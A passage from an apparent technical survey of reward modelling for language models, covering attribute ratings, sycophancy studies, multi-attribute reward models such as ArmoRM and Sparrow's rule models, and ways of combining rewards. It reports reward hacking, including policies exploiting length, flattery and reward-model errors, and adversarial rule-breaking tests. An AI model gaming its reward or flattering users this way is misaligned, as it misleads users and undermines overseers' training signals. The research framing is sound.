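Even if real connections and halos both push ratings together, the ratings for each attribute may still contain something specific to it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Their October 2026 analysis covers 1,396 people, 21 models and 29,347 replies.

Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI model be factual, well written, helpful, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in keeping with their own values. Chen and colleagues converted these ratings into relative priorities, so that someone who marked everything as important did not appear to have seven strong priorities. Participants then held a median of six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every reply from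 1 to 100. Afterwards they rated their favourite reply on the same seven attributes and explained why they chose it. Comparing one person's ratings of replies to the same message removes the effects of how difficult the request was and how lenient the rater was.

The researchers also computed twelve features from the text of each reply. Seven approximated the survey's attributes, and the other five measured properties the survey did not cover. The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features, holding constant the other features, the model and the reply's position on the screen.

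| Feature | Measurement | Attribute in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count (logarithm) | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity of reply to prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusal language | Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Formatted lines | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of three kinds of defect | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Caution | Warnings and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |

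The model's identity and the reply's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, adding the five unmentioned features raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. The unmentioned features therefore predicted ratings at least as well as the stand-ins did, and the stand-ins did not account for most of what they contributed.

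Some of the apparent importance of length and formatting probably reflects qualities that the crude stand-ins failed to capture, so these results do not mean that people care more about length than about facts. The stand-in for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words, and it barely tracked how factual people thought a reply was. Participants perceived longer replies as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and half the replies had 57 words or fewer, so extra words may often have carried useful information. They also perceived replies with lists as more helpful, and replies with refusal language as less helpful and less creative.

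The stand-in for coherence was one of two that clearly matched people's perceptions. It counted heavy repetition, invented continuations of the dialogue and text that broke off. People penalised these defects even when length was held constant, so preference ratings contain some information about coherence. But a standard deviation of length affected ratings about three and a half times as much. If a reward model learned these weights, a policy could offset more defects by writing longer replies.

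Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who valued an attribute more rewarded it more. With the text stand-ins, the average effect was zero. When they instead scored each model by how other participants had perceived it on each attribute, they found a clear effect of 0.85 rating points per standard deviation. Across the 21 models, these seven perceived attributes correlated with one another at 0.92 on average, which looks much like Beam's single factor. But when they removed the common part, what was left of each attribute still interacted with people's priorities, and the effect disappeared when they matched priorities with the wrong attributes. People who valued creativity, for instance, tended to favour models that others found creative, more than the models' general perceived quality would predict.

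A correlation of 0.92 can therefore hide real differences between attributes. The evidence is limited because the study was observational and recorded perceptions only of the replies people had chosen. The differences also did little to improve prediction. The most useful kinds of personal information that Chen and colleagues tried improved the prediction of people's choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved it by 1.11 points. A developer who only wants to predict which of two ordinary replies people will choose would find it hard to improve on a single score.

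The main study by Petrova and colleagues, with 23,404 participants and 28 models, likewise found differences that their pilot had seemed to rule out. Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning but eighth for communication, and Magistral Medium ranked second for the fluidity of conversation but twelfth for trust and safety. However, participants declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, and on the overall winner in only 10%. Ordinary conversations seldom gave them grounds for judging which model was safer, so attribute labels collected from such conversations may contain little information.

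### Liked but no better

The case for a separate quality score is strongest where people reward something that doesn't improve a reply or makes it worse. In an early example, Hosking and colleagues instructed several models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then compared annotators' error reports with their own careful checks. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies had more factual errors than ordinary ones, when those replies had fewer. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Llama 2, which was trained on human feedback, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, though the researchers called this evidence preliminary.

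Agreement with the user has a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies, which affirm the user's view regardless of its merits, 9% higher than that of other replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People could therefore distinguish what they enjoyed from what they found useful when asked about each separately.

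People prefer agreement only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose from critical to affirming replies, then fell as replies became flattering. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users trusted an ordinary assistant more than a deliberately objective one, and also more than sycophantic versions. A reward model trained only on critical to affirming replies could learn that more agreement is always better, and so reward flattery too.

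Asking users about the attribute directly does not always help. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had a model reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once by default, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default. The friend was also more likely to endorse the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way of seeing it. Ninety-four members of the public, rating a sample of the replies from 0 to 4, gave the friend 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist 2.78, a difference too small to matter.

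These raters also answered specific questions about endorsement, but by majority vote they caught only 18 of the 30 cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. A reward model trained on their helpfulness ratings would score the two personas almost equally, and one trained on their endorsement labels would miss many cases. Two language models used as judges agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average, though the trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about when endorsement occurred. Endorsement is not always a fault, because the writer may really have been wronged.

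People's preferences also depend on who they are and where they vote. In data from LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators penalised replies that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets trains a single reward score on conflicting judgements about refusal.

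### From ratings to a trained policy

All these correlations describe replies that people happened to rate, but training changes which replies a model gives. Suppose a starting model gives 2,000 replies with equal probability. For 1,997 of them, preference and quality are equal and follow a bell curve. The other three are four standard deviations above average in preference and four below in quality. Preference and quality still correlate at 0.95 across all 2,000, as in the Beam ratings. But if a developer trains on preference alone with β at 0.25, those three replies typically make up more than 80% of the policy's output under the exponential formula. A study that sampled 300 of the 2,000 replies would more likely than not miss all three.

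A low correlation would not prove that separate scores are necessary, since a policy may still produce many replies that are good in both respects. To find out, developers need to have people rate the trained policy's own output. Reflection drew this conclusion for Beam and treated fresh human labels as its main defence against over-optimisation. Earlier, under Beam's first training recipe, the model's scores had peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model.

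## How separate reward models are built

To build a score for one attribute, a developer writes a question about it for raters, collects their answers, trains a model to predict those answers, and tests the model on replies from the policy it will be used to train. The developer builds a preference score the same way, but asks raters a different question.

### From an attribute to a score

Developers often find attributes by watching a model fail. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions and could search the web for evidence. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it. They based the helpfulness rules on common failures of an earlier version, and most of these rules concern coherence, requiring Sparrow to make sense in context, stay on topic and not repeat itself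 needlessly. The earlier version rarely wrote anything harmful, so the researchers drew the rules about harm from published work and then looked for ways to make the model break them.

Narrow questions tend to get more consistent answers. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations against specific rules about harm and against one general rule. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule.

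Raters may need even a familiar word such as "coherence" explained. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset for which about 1,000 people rated replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At first, agreement between raters was 0.47 for helpfulness but only 0.17 for coherence. The team clarified points such as whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation, dropped unreliable raters, and kept only the three ratings of each reply that agreed most. Agreement then reached 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.39 for coherence, though some of the rise must come from discarding ratings that disagreed. Agreement on coherence may have stayed low because replies averaged 3.6 out of 4 for it, which left raters few real differences to agree about.

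Training a scorer also requires examples of failures, and a good model writes few incoherent replies. To collect more, Sparrow's developers showed people one rule and asked them to try to make the chatbot break it. Of the 866 ratings for the rule about making sense, 24% recorded a violation. But the failures people provoke may differ from the ones that training produces.

The form of the rater's answer determines the training loss. For yes-or-no labels, as for comparisons, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the rater's answer. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating.

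A reward model that is accurate on old replies can still misjudge replies from the policy it is training. Suppose a sensibleness scorer gives a policy's 200 highest-scoring replies an average probability of 0.95, but raters find only 160 of them (80%) sensible. The scorer is overrating the kind of replies that training will make more common. Sparrow's developers therefore had raters judge replies from each improved policy, and used those labels to help train the next reward models.

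### One classifier per attribute

LaMDA used its scores to choose among finished replies and to select training data, and did not use reinforcement learning. A single network wrote the replies and scored them. To score a candidate, the system appended the name of an attribute, such as "sensible", and used the network's probability of a rating of 1 as the score. Scoring each extra attribute required processing only a few more tokens.

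The system first discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sent the highest-scoring reply. Suppose a user writes that they are thinking of learning the cello, and the safety threshold is 0.8. The replies and probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate reply | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | LaMDA score | Score with equal weights |
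|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 1.03 |
| "Rent one first. Good cellos are expensive." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 3.80 | 1.90 |
| "A cello is a violin that gave up running." | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 3.38 | 1.98 |
| "Only spoilt children learn the cello." | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 4.06 | 2.22 |

The insult has the highest score, but the safety filter removes it before ranking, so the advice about renting ranks first. With equal weights, the joke would have narrowly ranked first, despite a 30% chance that it makes no sense.

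The weight of three on sensibleness affects the ranking only because the classifier's predictions are uncertain. Only sensible replies could count as specific, and only specific ones as interesting, so if every prediction were certain, the only possible scores would be 0, 3, 4 and 5, and any positive weights would rank the replies in the same order. In practice, the extra weight lowers the ranking of replies that might not make sense.

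Thoppilan and colleagues report large gains for their biggest model, which had 137 billion parameters. The share of sensible replies rose from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific ones from 49.8% to 77.1%, interesting ones from 15.8% to 23.2% and safe ones from 88.0% to 94.6%. The gains came partly from ranking and filtering replies, and partly from further training on 800,000 conversational turns that the classifiers selected from a pool of 2.5 million. A fully trained LaMDA with only 2 billion parameters gave specific replies 74.8% of the time, well above the largest model's 49.8% without this training.

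The raters who evaluated LaMDA answered the same kinds of questions as those who had labelled its training data. The gains are therefore good evidence that attribute scores can improve the attributes they measure, but not that users liked the replies more. Thoppilan and colleagues regretted merging many safety objectives into one label, because this made it hard to weight them differently.

### A preference model beside rule models

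Sparrow kept its rules separate and added a preference score. One reward model was trained on about 73,000 comparisons to predict which reply people would choose. The developers added a reply from an unrelated conversation to each comparison so that the model would learn to penalise off-topic replies, which meant that the preference score included some coherence training.

A second model judged whether Sparrow had followed each of 23 rules. Its input was a conversation, the text of one rule and a question about whether Sparrow had followed it, and its score was the probability of "yes". Because the rule was part of the input, one network could judge them all, and most of the computation for a conversation was reused across rules.

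For reinforcement learning, the reward for one of Sparrow's replies was

reward = N(preference) + average over rules of N(rule score) − length charge − formatting penalty

where N stands for normalisation: subtracting the running average of a score and dividing by its running standard deviation. The length charge was a small amount per token, and the formatting penalty was a large one for malformed replies.

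Without normalisation, a rule score lies between 0 and 1, while a preference score can be any number. If preference scores had a standard deviation of 2, an ordinary difference in preference could outweigh the worst possible rule violation. After normalisation, one standard deviation of either score counts as one point.

Normalisation also weights the rules in ways that nobody chose. Once nearly every reply follows a rule, that rule's scores vary less, so a small lapse lowers the normalised score more than before. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.02, a reply that scores 0.95 when the average is 0.99 gets a normalised score of −2 on that rule. Averaging over rules makes each lapse count less. With 20 rules, that −2 lowers the total reward by only 0.1, which a preference score a tenth of a standard deviation higher can offset.

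Sparrow could also generate eight candidate responses and choose among them with a different formula. It converted the preference score to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the geometric mean of the rule scores. One very low score reduces the geometric mean more than it reduces the ordinary average. If 19 rules score 0.95 and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.76.

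When the team trained on preference alone, people chose the model's replies much more often, but the model also broke more rules when people tried to make it. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules make better classifiers. They used 538 conversations to train one model to judge each rule and another to judge only whether any rule had been broken. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random harmless conversation. The model that judged each rule scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. However, only the model that judged each rule had a written question in its input, so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from the separate labels.

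### One network with several outputs

NVIDIA's researchers put all the attributes into one network. The original dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), had 37,000 rated replies. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues collected 21,362, mostly from stronger models. They took a language model and added a final layer that turns its internal representation of a reply into five numbers, one for each attribute. In training, the loss for one reply is the sum over the attributes of

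(predicted rating − average human rating)²

A reward model trained on ratings has a fixed scale, so its scores can be compared across messages. A Bradley–Terry model is trained on comparisons, and only the differences between its scores for replies to the same message are meaningful. A reply with a score of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a reply to a different message with a score of 2.

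The five attributes overlapped to different degrees. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, so, judging by these ratings, a separate correctness score adds little. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at only 0.50, down from 0.63 in the older dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer models, whose replies were mostly coherent.

ArmoRM went further, with 19 attributes from eight datasets. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from a single-score reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and trained a new output layer to predict the 19 ratings. They then added a small gating network, which converts the user's message into a set of weights. The weights are never negative and always add up to one. The final score is

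R = g₁ × r₁ + g₂ × r₂ + … + g₁₉ × r₁₉

where each r is an attribute score, after a correction for length, and each g is the weight that the gating network gives it for this message.

Suppose only helpfulness and safety matter. A detailed answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. For a maths question, the gating network might give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the answer wins by 0.74 to 0.27. For a question about making a poison, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would make the refusal win by 0.76 to 0.32. With these scores, any fixed pair of weights would give the same result for both questions. The researchers trained the gating network on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, rather than setting the weights by hand.

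ArmoRM therefore combines both approaches, learning its attribute scores from ratings and how to weight them from comparisons between replies. Its frozen network had also learned from comparisons, so all 19 scores depend on a representation built to predict overall preference. They are easier to inspect than a single preference score, but may still share its errors.

Some evidence suggests that the design changes how a reward model works internally. *reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a single-score model of about the same size. It measured how far through each network's layers a pair of replies had to pass before half of their final score difference appeared. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through, whatever the attribute. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's several outputs and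 gating network, but the two models were also trained differently.

### Judges with written criteria

Since 2024, language models prompted with written criteria have done much of the scoring that these specially trained classifiers used to do. The prompt contains the conversation, the reply, a description of the attribute and a scale. The model, or judge, gives a mark, often after writing out its reasoning. A developer can use that mark directly or average all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.1 to a mark of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the average is 4.2.

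Sparrow's rule model also took the text of the rule as part of its input, but it needed thousands of labelled conversations. A capable general model can apply a new criterion as soon as someone writes it down. If the criterion is badly worded, the developer can reword it instead of paying for new labels. People still have to check the judge's scores, but this takes far fewer labels than training a scorer.

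A broad criterion such as "rate the coherence of this reply" is prone to the halo effect. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) found that checking separate facts limited the effect, so dividing coherence into narrower questions may help. A judge could check whether a reply contradicts an earlier message, repeats something already said or fails to respond to the last message. In the scarecrow conversation, the repeated punchline would fail the second check, however much the user laughed. But each added check requires someone to choose another weight.

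Judges can also detect things that ordinary raters miss, such as the endorsements in the study by Chi and colleagues. For such attributes, a judge checked against a few expert labels may be more reliable than a scorer trained on many ratings from the public.

Language models used as judges have biases, such as favouring whichever reply comes first or last in the prompt. To address this, *ODIN* (2024), a study of reply length, had GPT-4 compare each pair twice, with the order reversed. A reply counted as the winner only if it won both comparisons, or won one and tied the other. This method requires twice as many comparisons, and it doesn't correct a preference for long replies, because that preference is the same in either order.

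Some developers still train scorers. Meta has trained one to predict users' heart reactions, for which no written criterion exists, while Beam's developers used a judge. ArmoRM is now used mainly in research. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on pairs of its 19 scores and tested them on five, three of which were not used in training.

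### When one score measures another

A score can measure something other than what it is named for. The most familiar example is length. People often choose longer replies, so a developer who trains a score on their choices and calls it "quality" will get longer replies. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute scores were strongly correlated with its verbosity score, so adding them up would have rewarded length many times over.

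Their correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own λ, the multiple of the verbosity score that is subtracted from the attribute's score. It was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If λ is 0.4 for helpfulness, a long reply that scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity drops to 1.9, while a shorter reply that scores 3.0 and 2 drops to 2.2 and now ranks higher. Because λ is fixed, the correlation may return during training, as changes in the policy's replies can change the relationship between length and the other scores.

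*ODIN* builds the separation into the training of the reward model. The network has two outputs, Q for quality and L for length. Their sum has to predict people's choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Two further terms push the outputs apart:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

|overlap between the weights of Q and the weights of L|

The loss is lowest when L follows length perfectly, Q has no correlation with it, and the two outputs use different features of the network's representation. Setting Q's weights to zero could also reduce both extra terms, so the researchers fixed the size of the weights to prevent this. After training, they discarded L and used only Q as the reward.

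The reward models were trained on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings, and tested on a separate set. In the test set, people had chosen the longer reply 66% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer reply (%) | Accuracy when people chose the shorter reply (%) | Accuracy overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 86.8 | 39.3 | 70.1 |
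| Q from *ODIN* | 82.4 | 45.4 | 69.2 |

When people preferred the shorter reply, the single-score model was wrong more than half the time. Its respectable overall accuracy depended heavily on people usually preferring the longer reply. *ODIN* cut the correlation between its scores and reply length to almost zero (−0.03) and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But it was still wrong more than half the time when people preferred the shorter reply, presumably because longer replies also tend to have more of other features people like, such as detail.

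The change also improved the trained policy. At the same average reply length, GPT-4 rated policies trained on Q above those trained on the single score, except when replies were unusually short. Eight students who compared a sample of replies also preferred those from the policies trained on Q. Penalizing the policy for each token during reinforcement learning helped too, but less.

The method works for length because a program can count it. To remove warmth or agreement from a quality score in the same way, a developer would first need a reliable way to measure them. The researchers note that a model can't separate attributes without some guidance of this kind, and they assume labels for all but one of the attributes. Removing the effect of length completely may also be a mistake, since extra words can carry useful information, as they may have in the PRISM replies.

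Another option is to keep length as a score and let users decide how much it counts. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a model whose users could set weights for helpfulness and verbosity. Someone who wanted short answers could choose 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. This avoids the question of whether length is good in general, but it works only if the helpfulness score does not also measure length.

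### How well separate scores predict choices

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of replies in which one reply is known to be better or preferred. The model is right about a pair if it scores that reply higher. RewardBench, a public benchmark with 2,985 such pairs in its main categories, was the standard test in 2024. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used RewardBench to compare ArmoRM with the single-score model they had built it from.

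| RewardBench category | Single score (%) | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat, harder pairs | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM did better overall than the single-score model. It gained most on reasoning and on harder chat pairs, but did slightly worse on ordinary chat and on the older test sets of people's preferences. This was not a controlled test of separate scores, because ArmoRM was trained on additional datasets. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, scored 84.2% overall, about the same as the single-score model.

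The *HelpSteer2* results suggest that the quality of labels matters more than having several for each reply. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different datasets. It scored 88.8% on RewardBench's main categories with the new ratings, but only 66.1% with the original *HelpSteer* ratings, which cover the same five attributes. With the simple comparisons in HH-RLHF, it scored 73.9%. The two versions of HelpSteer differed in the strength of the models that wrote the replies and the care taken over the ratings.

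A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), comes closest to a fair comparison of ratings and preferences, since it collected both. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best Bradley–Terry model, trained on preferences, scored 92.7%. The best ratings model predicted only helpfulness, so including the other four attributes did not improve accuracy. Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7%, which the researchers attribute to the two kinds of label containing complementary information. NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), contains human preferences across more tasks and languages.

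These scores are from 2024 and do not show how today's reward models rank. The best models already scored above 90%, so the benchmark could do little to distinguish better ones. As in the rating studies, separate scores bring little or no gain in predicting people's choices. *ODIN* and ArmoRM were both slightly less accurate than a single score on held-out preferences.

That is a weak argument against using them in training. In the *ODIN* study, the single-score model predicted choices slightly better than Q but produced a worse policy, because part of its accuracy came from length. A benchmark of fixed replies cannot show how accurate a score will remain once a policy starts to exploit it. It also doesn't measure whether the scores identify which attribute a reply lacks.

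### What separate scores cost

Separate scores require less extra computation and memory than one might expect. In NVIDIA's design, each extra output adds a single row of weights. Sparrow's reinforcement learning ran five models at once, but they shared 64 of their 80 layers, which greatly reduced memory use.

Labels for separate scores cost more. Every *HelpSteer2* reply had at least three raters, and the team discarded about half of all the ratings it collected. LaMDA needed one set of 6,400 conversations for quality and another of 8,000 for safety. Some labels are also unpleasant to produce, so DeepMind collected less data on rules about insults and stereotypes to protect its raters. These were among the rules on which Sparrow did not improve. Ratings also reflect the views of the people who give them. All of *HelpSteer*'s raters lived in the United States, and its developers warn that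 other cultures may have different ideas of what is helpful.

Extra scores also cannot cover attributes that nobody listed. LaMDA had scores for sensibleness, specificity, interestingness and safety, yet it sometimes promised to answer a question later, tried to end the conversation early or invented details about the user. DeepMind looked for such gaps by asking some people to provoke any kind of harm, rather than break a particular rule. At least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered, such as the disclosure of dangerous information. Broad questions produce less consistent labels than narrow ones, but they can reveal problems that narrow ones miss.

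## How separate scores are combined for training

Each reinforcement learning update needs one number per reply, so a developer with several scores must either merge them or train several models and merge those. The merging rule determines which weaknesses in a reply can be offset by a high score elsewhere.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule gives each score a fixed weight and adds the results:

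reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

The weights are hard to interpret unless the scores share a scale, so Sparrow's developers divided each score by its running standard deviation. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead scales every score to roughly 0 to 1. With a fixed range, a given score means the same thing throughout training, but a few extreme scores can squeeze the rest into a narrow band.

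Scores from separate reward models can be hard to normalise to a common scale. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) suspected this was why, in *Personalized Soups*, they got better results from one reward model, prompted with each preference in turn, than from a separate reward model for each.

Developers then have to choose the weights, which can change how a system behaves. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) examined this choice in systems that helped people find restaurants, hotels, televisions or laptops. By convention, such a system earned 20 points for completing the task and lost 1 point per turn. If the reward for success is too large, the system doesn't learn to avoid irritating habits such as repeating itself, and if it is too small, the system offers unsuitable options before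 it has found out what the user wants.

Ultes and colleagues trained one policy that took the weights on the scores as an input, and drew new weights at random for each of 3,000 practice conversations. They then tested the policy with nine weightings and picked one by hand. They usually chose one near the point where a higher weight on success stopped raising the success rate. Training a separate policy for each weighting took 9,000 conversations.

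The best reward for success depended on the task, and the chosen values ranged from 14 to 47. In the laptop task, the new value raised the success rate from 44.6% to 54.6%, though conversations grew from 7.5 turns to 8.7. In the Cambridge restaurant task, the search picked too low a value, and success fell from 88.8% to 86.2%. The users were simulated, so a program could check whether each task had succeeded. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so a developer would need people to judge the policy trained with each weighting.

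The number of possible weightings also grows quickly with the number of scores. In steps of 0.1, two weights that add up to one allow 11 combinations, and three allow 66. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) built the weighted sum into a method that trains directly on comparisons, which cut the computation needed to about a third. The method still needs a new model for each weighting.

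### The Pareto front

A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute offset a low score on another. Suppose one reply scores 4 for preference and 0 for sensibleness, and another scores 2 and 1. With equal weights, the nonsensical reply wins by 4 to 3. If the developer instead adds a gate that gives zero reward to any reply with sensibleness below 0.5, the sensible reply wins. A weight above 2 on sensibleness would also reverse this result, but a Bradley–Terry preference score has no upper limit, so training might still produce a nonsensical reply that scores 10 for preference.

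Some compromises are out of reach for any set of weights. An outcome is on the *Pareto front* if no available alternative improves one score without lowering another. Suppose a message has three possible replies, with these scores for preference and sensibleness:

- a charming reply that makes no sense: (1, 0)
- a dull reply that makes sense: (0, 1)
- a modest reply with some of each quality: (0.4, 0.4)

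All three replies are on the Pareto front. If preference has weight w and sensibleness has weight 1 − w, the charming reply totals w, the dull one totals 1 − w, and the modest one always totals 0.4. Since at least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, the modest reply never has the highest total.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a fisherman who could catch fish or gather wood. They trained policies on nine different weighted sums of the two rewards. The results did not consistently follow the weights, and one activity often displaced the other.

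The problem is smaller when scores are averaged over a policy's replies than when each reply is judged alone. A policy that gives the charming reply half the time and the dull one half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the modest reply on both scores. A developer who cares only about averages therefore loses little by using a weighted sum, because policies can mix replies in any proportion. But a user gets one reply at a time, and neither reply is both charming and sensible, so the policy would look balanced on average even though half its replies were nonsense.

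A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If the starting model gives the three replies equal probability, training with β at 0.1 on an equally weighted average of the scores gives the modest reply a probability of about 16%. If the developer multiplies the two scores instead, the modest reply gets a reward of 0.16, the others get zero, and the modest reply's probability rises to about 71%.

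### Gates and products

Multiplying the scores means that a low score reduces the effect of gains in the others. If a reply's sensibleness is 0.1, a gain in preference raises the reward by only a tenth as much as it would if sensibleness were 1. The scores must not be negative, because two scores of −2 would multiply to a reward of +4.

In practice, multiplying rewards has not clearly beaten adding them. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and safety rewards, once with their sum and once with their product. On three test sets, the model trained on the sum averaged 3.26, 3.53 and 5.57, and the model trained on the product averaged 3.25, 3.53 and 5.57. On science questions, where the two rewards were for correct answers and correct formatting, the sum did better for two of three models and the product did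 better for the third.

A gate is stricter than a product, but a failing reply must receive a lower reward than any passing reply can. If the developer has normalised preference scores to average zero, a failing reply that receives 0 does better than a sensible reply with a preference score of −1. Policies could then learn to write nonsense whenever a sensible reply would score below zero. A gate also gives no guidance when every sampled reply fails, since all of them receive the same reward. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it treats predicted sensibleness scores of 0.49 and 0.51 quite differently, although the classifier can hardly distinguish such replies.

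Gates are especially useful when one score is much easier to raise than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study, trained models to solve maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. The models first learned to be brief, and their accuracy dropped early in training. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

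The researchers then gave the brevity reward only for correct answers. The table shows that model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when trained with the paper's own method.

| Training | Correct (%) | Over the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Separate rewards | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Brevity reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate raised accuracy but led to fewer long answers. It also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight on brevity now steadily increased the share of long answers. In dialogue, preference may be the easier score to raise, since flattery is easier to learn than keeping track of a long conversation. Giving the preference reward only to sensible replies would follow the same pattern.

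Sensibleness works well as a gate because it is a yes-or-no attribute and most replies from a decent model already pass. A gate on specificity would do more harm, because a vague reply such as "That's nice" is sometimes the right one.

### Constraints

It may be easier to name an acceptable failure rate than a weight. A developer could, for example, ask for the highest possible preference score with no more than 5% of replies nonsensical. The usual way to train under such a constraint is to charge for each failure:

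reward = preference − λ × cost

Here the cost is 1 for a nonsensical reply and 0 for a sensible one. The weight λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to preference training, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. Annotators compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The safety labels were used to train the cost model to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below. The researchers then alternated between updating the policy and updating λ. After three rounds of collecting data and training, human evaluators found the 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and less harmful than before. The researchers report that the method balanced the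 two goals better than fixed weights did.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives an explicit rule for updating the multiplier:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × excess cost

The excess cost is the average cost minus the limit, and α sets the step size. Suppose the limit on nonsense is 5%, α is 5 and λ starts at 1. The failure rates below are invented.

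| Update | Nonsensical replies (%) | Excess cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | +0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 9 | +0.04 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.01 | 2.04 |

In practice, the average cost comes from a sample of replies and is noisy, so *Safe RLHF-V* uses a moving average.

Once λ settles, the policy in effect maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with a weight that training found from the developer's target. A nonsensical reply can therefore still score higher than a sensible one if people like it enough, provided such replies stay rare.

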